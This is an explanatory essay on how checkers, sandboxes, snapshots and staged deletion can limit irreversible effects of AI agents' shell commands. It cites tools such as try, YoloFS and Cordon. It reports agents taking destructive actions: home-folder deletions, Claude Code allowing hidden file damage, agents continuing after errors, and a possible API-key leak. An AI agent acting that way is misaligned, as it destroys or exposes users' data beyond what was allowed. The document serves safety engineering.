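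When an agent works with files, most disturbances are facts that nobody has looked up, such as whether a folder contains links. A cautious checker could approve a command only if it is harmless whatever those facts turn out to be. But in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues point out that almost any command-line script is dangerous in some strange environment. Warning about every possibility "would flag nearly every part of any program". The cart's engineers had the same problem when they assumed disturbances so large that the cart could no longer move.

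Feedback is also less effective at correcting a software agent's errors. A cart that has drifted 5 centimetres can move back, but an agent that has overwritten a file can't restore it without a saved copy. The agent must also notice the error, and in 68 percent of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

A software agent can usually stop safely, but stopping halfway through a task can be unsafe. For example, the agent might have taken money out of one account and not yet put it into another. Databases handle this with transactions, which are groups of steps that either all take effect or all fail.

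### Actions that nobody can take back

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those that change nothing, those that can be exactly reversed, those that can only be compensated for by another action, and those that are irreversible. It takes the idea of compensation from database research of the 1980s, in which each step of a long task has a compensating step. In an example from *Task-State Governance* (2026), an agent sends a notification by mistake and then sends a cancellation, but the recipients have still read the notification.

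Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a system exactly to an earlier state. The system must have a full record of that state, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. They sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, 115 (57 percent) fell into the least reversible class. The labels are drafts based mainly on each tool's broadest effect, so they don't show how often agents take irreversible actions. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI assistant's help, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were stricter.

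Messages are hard to take back because people react to them. Suppose an agent mistakenly tells a team that a server will shut down at noon. By the time it sends a correction, one person may have moved their data and another may have cancelled a customer demonstration. Engineers can measure how hard the wind blows on a cart, but they have no comparable way to bound how people will react to a message. Ma and colleagues similarly note that when a driver waits, creeps forward or accelerates, each action changes how other road users behave.

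Even reading can have irreversible effects. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a service failure. The agent reads logs that contain an API key (a password for programs), summarises them and prepares a message for the team's chat. Each step is routine, but together they could leak the key. A checker for software therefore has to control what the agent reads and track where that information goes.

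### What the text of a command leaves open

Training cannot produce a perfect predictor of what programs do. *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024) summarises two classical results that rule this out. No method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish, and Rice's theorem extends this limit to essentially every interesting question about what programs do.

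No predictor can always tell whether a script will delete a certain folder. If one could, we could take any program that never touches the folder, add a final line that deletes the folder, and use the predictor to find out whether the original program ever finishes, which no method can determine in every case.

A sound checker is still possible, because it can block any command it can't work out. It can also stop every command after one minute, so it only has to determine what the command does within that minute. A test run can help with this.

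When several programs run at once, the result can depend on the order of their steps. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019), a mathematical model of the Unix command line, notes that commands can start jobs in the background. Suppose one job writes a report into a folder while another empties the folder. The report remains only if the first job writes it after the second has finished deleting. Two jobs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a test run shows only one of them.

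Much of what a command does also depends on settings and files that its text doesn't mention. Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues found in *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization* that analysing a script often requires knowing the current state of the command line and the files. *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (2022) gives an example that applies directly to hidden links. Nobody can tell from a program's code whether two names refer to the same file, because that depends on the links and the current state of the file system.

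A 2015 bug in the updater for Steam, a video game store, shows how serious this can be. The script worked out the path of its own folder, stored it in a variable and later deleted everything under that path. If a user started the script from inside that folder, the variable could end up empty, and the same line would then delete every file on the computer that the user had permission to change.

Lazarek and colleagues built a tool called SaSh that finds this bug in about five seconds. SaSh analyses a script without running it, using symbols that each stand for many possible values. In 61 faulty scripts, it found 115 of 116 known bugs, and it raised no false alarms about those bugs in the corrected versions. To avoid constant warnings, SaSh assumes that conditions are mostly favourable, so it would probably miss a link hidden in a folder. The one bug it missed was in a script that deleted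 a folder chosen by the user, which is often what the user wants.

SaSh also needs a description of what each command does to files. *Caruca* (2025) derives such descriptions from records of real runs.

The state of an outside service isn't on the agent's computer. A price may have changed, or the service may be down. If the connection drops just after the agent submits a payment, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and trying again could pay twice. *AgentRewind* (2026) avoids a related problem when it takes an agent back to an earlier point in a task, by reusing the recorded results of earlier calls instead of repeating the calls.

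### Solving the deletion example in stages

In the deletion example, a folder that appears to hold old temporary files also contains a link to live data, and the deletion tool follows links. A checker can deal with this in five stages.

| Stage | Errors it catches | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|
| List every file the command could touch | Harm that depends on a listed unknown | Unknowns that nobody listed |
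| Settle the unknowns with read-only queries | Wrong or missing facts, such as the link | Facts that change later, and mistakes about how the tool works |
| Rehearse on a copy | Mistakes about what the tool does to files | Effects outside the copy, and later changes |
| Take a snapshot | Losses that somebody notices in time | Effects on other people and services |
| Delete in small steps and compare | Differences from the rehearsal | Harm that the comparison doesn't measure |

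The checker first lists the unknowns: where the path leads, whether the folder contains links, whether the tool follows them, and whether any program is using the files. A link could lead anywhere, so the command could affect every file the user has permission to delete. The checker has to block the command for now, but the list shows which questions to answer next.

The checker then replaces every variable in the path with its value, lists the links and their targets, and checks which programs have files open. In this example, the list shows one link to a folder with 2,300 live files. If the checker's model includes the fact that the tool follows links, the checker rejects the command, and the agent can propose a deletion that skips the link. The same queries could have exposed the mistakes behind the GPT-5.6 home-folder deletions and the reported Claude Code deletion.

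Ma and colleagues likewise recommend gathering more information, or waiting, when important questions remain open before an irreversible action. The agent should also be careful with the queries it uses to gather that information. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a database command that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, can still call a function that changes something.

If the checker wrongly predicts that the tool will remove links without following them, a rehearsal can reveal the mistake. Rehearsing on an ordinary copy of the folder is unsafe, though, because a link in the copy could still point to the live data, and deleting the copy could destroy that data.

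*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues) presents a tool called try that avoids this problem. It gives a command a private view of the whole file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into a separate layer. There, the link leads to a private version of the live data, so the rehearsal shows 2,300 deletions outside the folder while the real files stay intact. The user can then discard the changes or apply some or all of them.

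The rehearsal soon goes out of date. If another program writes to the folder at random times, on average once an hour, the chance of a write is 0.8 percent in the next 30 seconds and 15 percent in the ten minutes a user might take to approve the deletion. Just before the deletion, the checker should therefore confirm that the files are still the ones it examined.

A snapshot of the folder and the live data protects against mistakes that all the earlier stages missed. But the user wanted disk space, and the snapshot must keep the files' contents to restore them. If it is on the same disk, the space becomes free only when someone deletes the snapshot, which is the irreversible step. Keeping the snapshot for two weeks gives people time to notice that something is missing.

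Finally, the agent deletes 100 files at a time. Each batch should free 400 megabytes and change nothing outside the folder, and any other result stops the process. The limit has to apply to the number of files deleted, because a single command that follows the link could delete all 2,300 live files.

Even with all five stages, the agent could delete logs that an auditor needs months later, because the snapshot would be gone by then. Preventing this requires a safety specification that protects the logs.

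### Learned predictions or real copies

For effects on the user's own computer, running a command in a private copy is much more accurate than a learned prediction. Lamprou and colleagues tested try, a tool that runs commands this way, on 25 programs, and the output and final files matched those of an ordinary run every time. *Qwen-AgentWorld* compared models at predicting a terminal's replies, and the best scored 59 out of 100. The scoring accepts any plausible value for details such as process numbers, which identify running programs, so an agent that used a predicted number in its next command could shut down the wrong program.

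Running a copy takes time. Scripts written by a chatbot took between 1.1 and 1.9 times as long with `try`. The paper's text gives 8.3 times as the largest slowdown in any test, but its results table includes two very short trial runs that took 70 and 83 times as long, probably because setting up the private view takes a fixed amount of time. Learned predictions are slow too, since each one requires a call to a language model.

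Running a command on a private copy of the files can still send data over the internet, whereas predicting its effects changes nothing. A user can cut off the network in `try`, but programs that need it may then fail, and the user learns less from the rehearsal. Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` to contain accidents, not malicious programs that attempt to escape.

Developers cannot make a private copy of a bank or another company's website. They can build a simulated one, but *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) notes that the simulation only approximates background steps such as payments. Learned prediction is therefore most needed for outside services, but the earlier scores for search results showed that it is weak there.

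Some systems combine prediction with real execution. *SWE-World* (2026) really edits the files in a programming task but uses a model to predict what happens when the agent runs the code, so it doesn't need a full environment for each project. A safety checker should usually run the code in isolation instead, because hidden effects occur when the code runs, and use predictions for services it can't copy. *MLE-World* (2026) predicts the results of machine learning experiments and also decides when to run one for real. A checker could use a similar rule for risky commands.

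### How well undo works so far

Zhong and colleagues examined harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks. Of the cases where they knew whether recovery was possible, 40 percent caused permanent loss and only 31 percent were easy to repair. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's file changes separate until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. The agent and the user can see what a command did to the files before the changes become permanent, so nobody has to predict its effects on them.

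Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code allowed the damage in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the changes as part of the task, but they still needed the user's approval. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so damage would be harder to spot in a real project. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it, and needed the user's input 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9.

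Frequent snapshots can add little running time. *Planarian* (2026) took a snapshot after every tool call in nine system administration tasks and added about 1 percent to the running time, compared with 20 percent for full snapshots.

*Cordon* describes a system that delays effects outside the computer by holding messages and other external actions in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. Its developers tested it on 45 multi-step tasks that all broke a safety rule under ordinary execution. It stopped all 45 violations before they took effect, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14. Undoing local changes took a median of 4 milliseconds. However, the system can't take back a message after releasing it. An outbox is also of little help when the agent needs a reply to continue, because the message then has to go out before the task is finished.

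Waghmare and Sufi tested a simpler rule on recordings of earlier agent runs. After an agent has read any data, it must ask the user before doing anything that could send data to a destination the user hasn't approved. This rule would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could analyse, compared with 18 for a rule that requires approval only for changes. The difference of 11 came from treating visits to websites as possible leaks. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the simpler rule added nine approval requests to the other rule's 1,895. The test doesn't show whether users would have refused the requests.

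Restoring a snapshot can also do damage because it erases any changes other people have made since it was taken. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested undoing one change while keeping a later, valid one. Restoring a full snapshot predictably failed in all 300 trials. Saving only the affected items worked best when the system knew exactly what they were. Waghmare and Sufi found that merging the old and new versions of a file preserved a colleague's work if the edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits overlapped, a person had to decide. They also found that the documented way to undo a commit in Git, a system that tracks versions of files, didn't fully restore the earlier state if the user had been in the middle of a merge.

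Another approach is to plan the compensating steps in advance. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM has a language model write these steps when it sets up a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions that a separate agent can reverse. Writing compensating steps in advance also requires predicting what state a failure will leave behind. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes accepting a task's results only if they meet set conditions, and otherwise undoing or compensating for them.

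Few systems can do any of this yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Methods for undoing effects on the outside world were even rarer.

### A validation file for a deletion checker

The validation methods for digital twins carry over well. A file for the deletion checker could contain the following.

| Part | Contents |
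|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to approve one deletion command on one particular computer |
| Domain of use | Tested operating systems, file systems and tool versions, with local folders only |
| Age of the data | When the checker read each fact, and how old it may be |
| Known gaps | Effects on outside services and on people who use the files |
| Test cases | Links, empty variables, unusual file names, and other programs writing at the same time |
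| Acceptance limits | The highest permitted rates of false approvals and false blocks, set before testing |
| Recovery tests | Results of real restorations, including some after another person has changed the files |
| Operating record | The predicted and actual changes for every approved command |
| Reasons to retest | A new version of the tool, operating system or agent |

Each harmful test case should have a harmless counterpart that looks the same from the command alone, such as the same folder without the link. Otherwise the checker could pass by blocking every unusual command. To show with 95 percent confidence that the checker misses fewer than one harmful command in 1,000, developers need about 3,000 harmful test cases without a miss. At a minute each, these would take 50 hours on one computer, or less on several. The result applies only if the tests resemble the commands the agent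 will propose.

Software also makes false blocks easier to measure. Developers can run a sample of blocked deletions in private copies and count how many were harmless, whereas nobody can see what a blocked push would have done to the cart.

The checker also needs to compare the current situation with the validation file before each decision. Ma and colleagues suggest four checks: that the observations are recent, that the model applies, that evidence supports the stated limits on risk, and that a backup plan is feasible. If nobody has tested the computer's version of the deletion tool, the second check fails, and the checker should block the command or ask a person.

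*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes measuring a model's error continuously as conditions change, and using the result to limit how far ahead an agent plans. The deletion checker could limit its batch size in the same way. If its predictions became less accurate, it could reduce each batch from 100 files to ten until developers found the cause.
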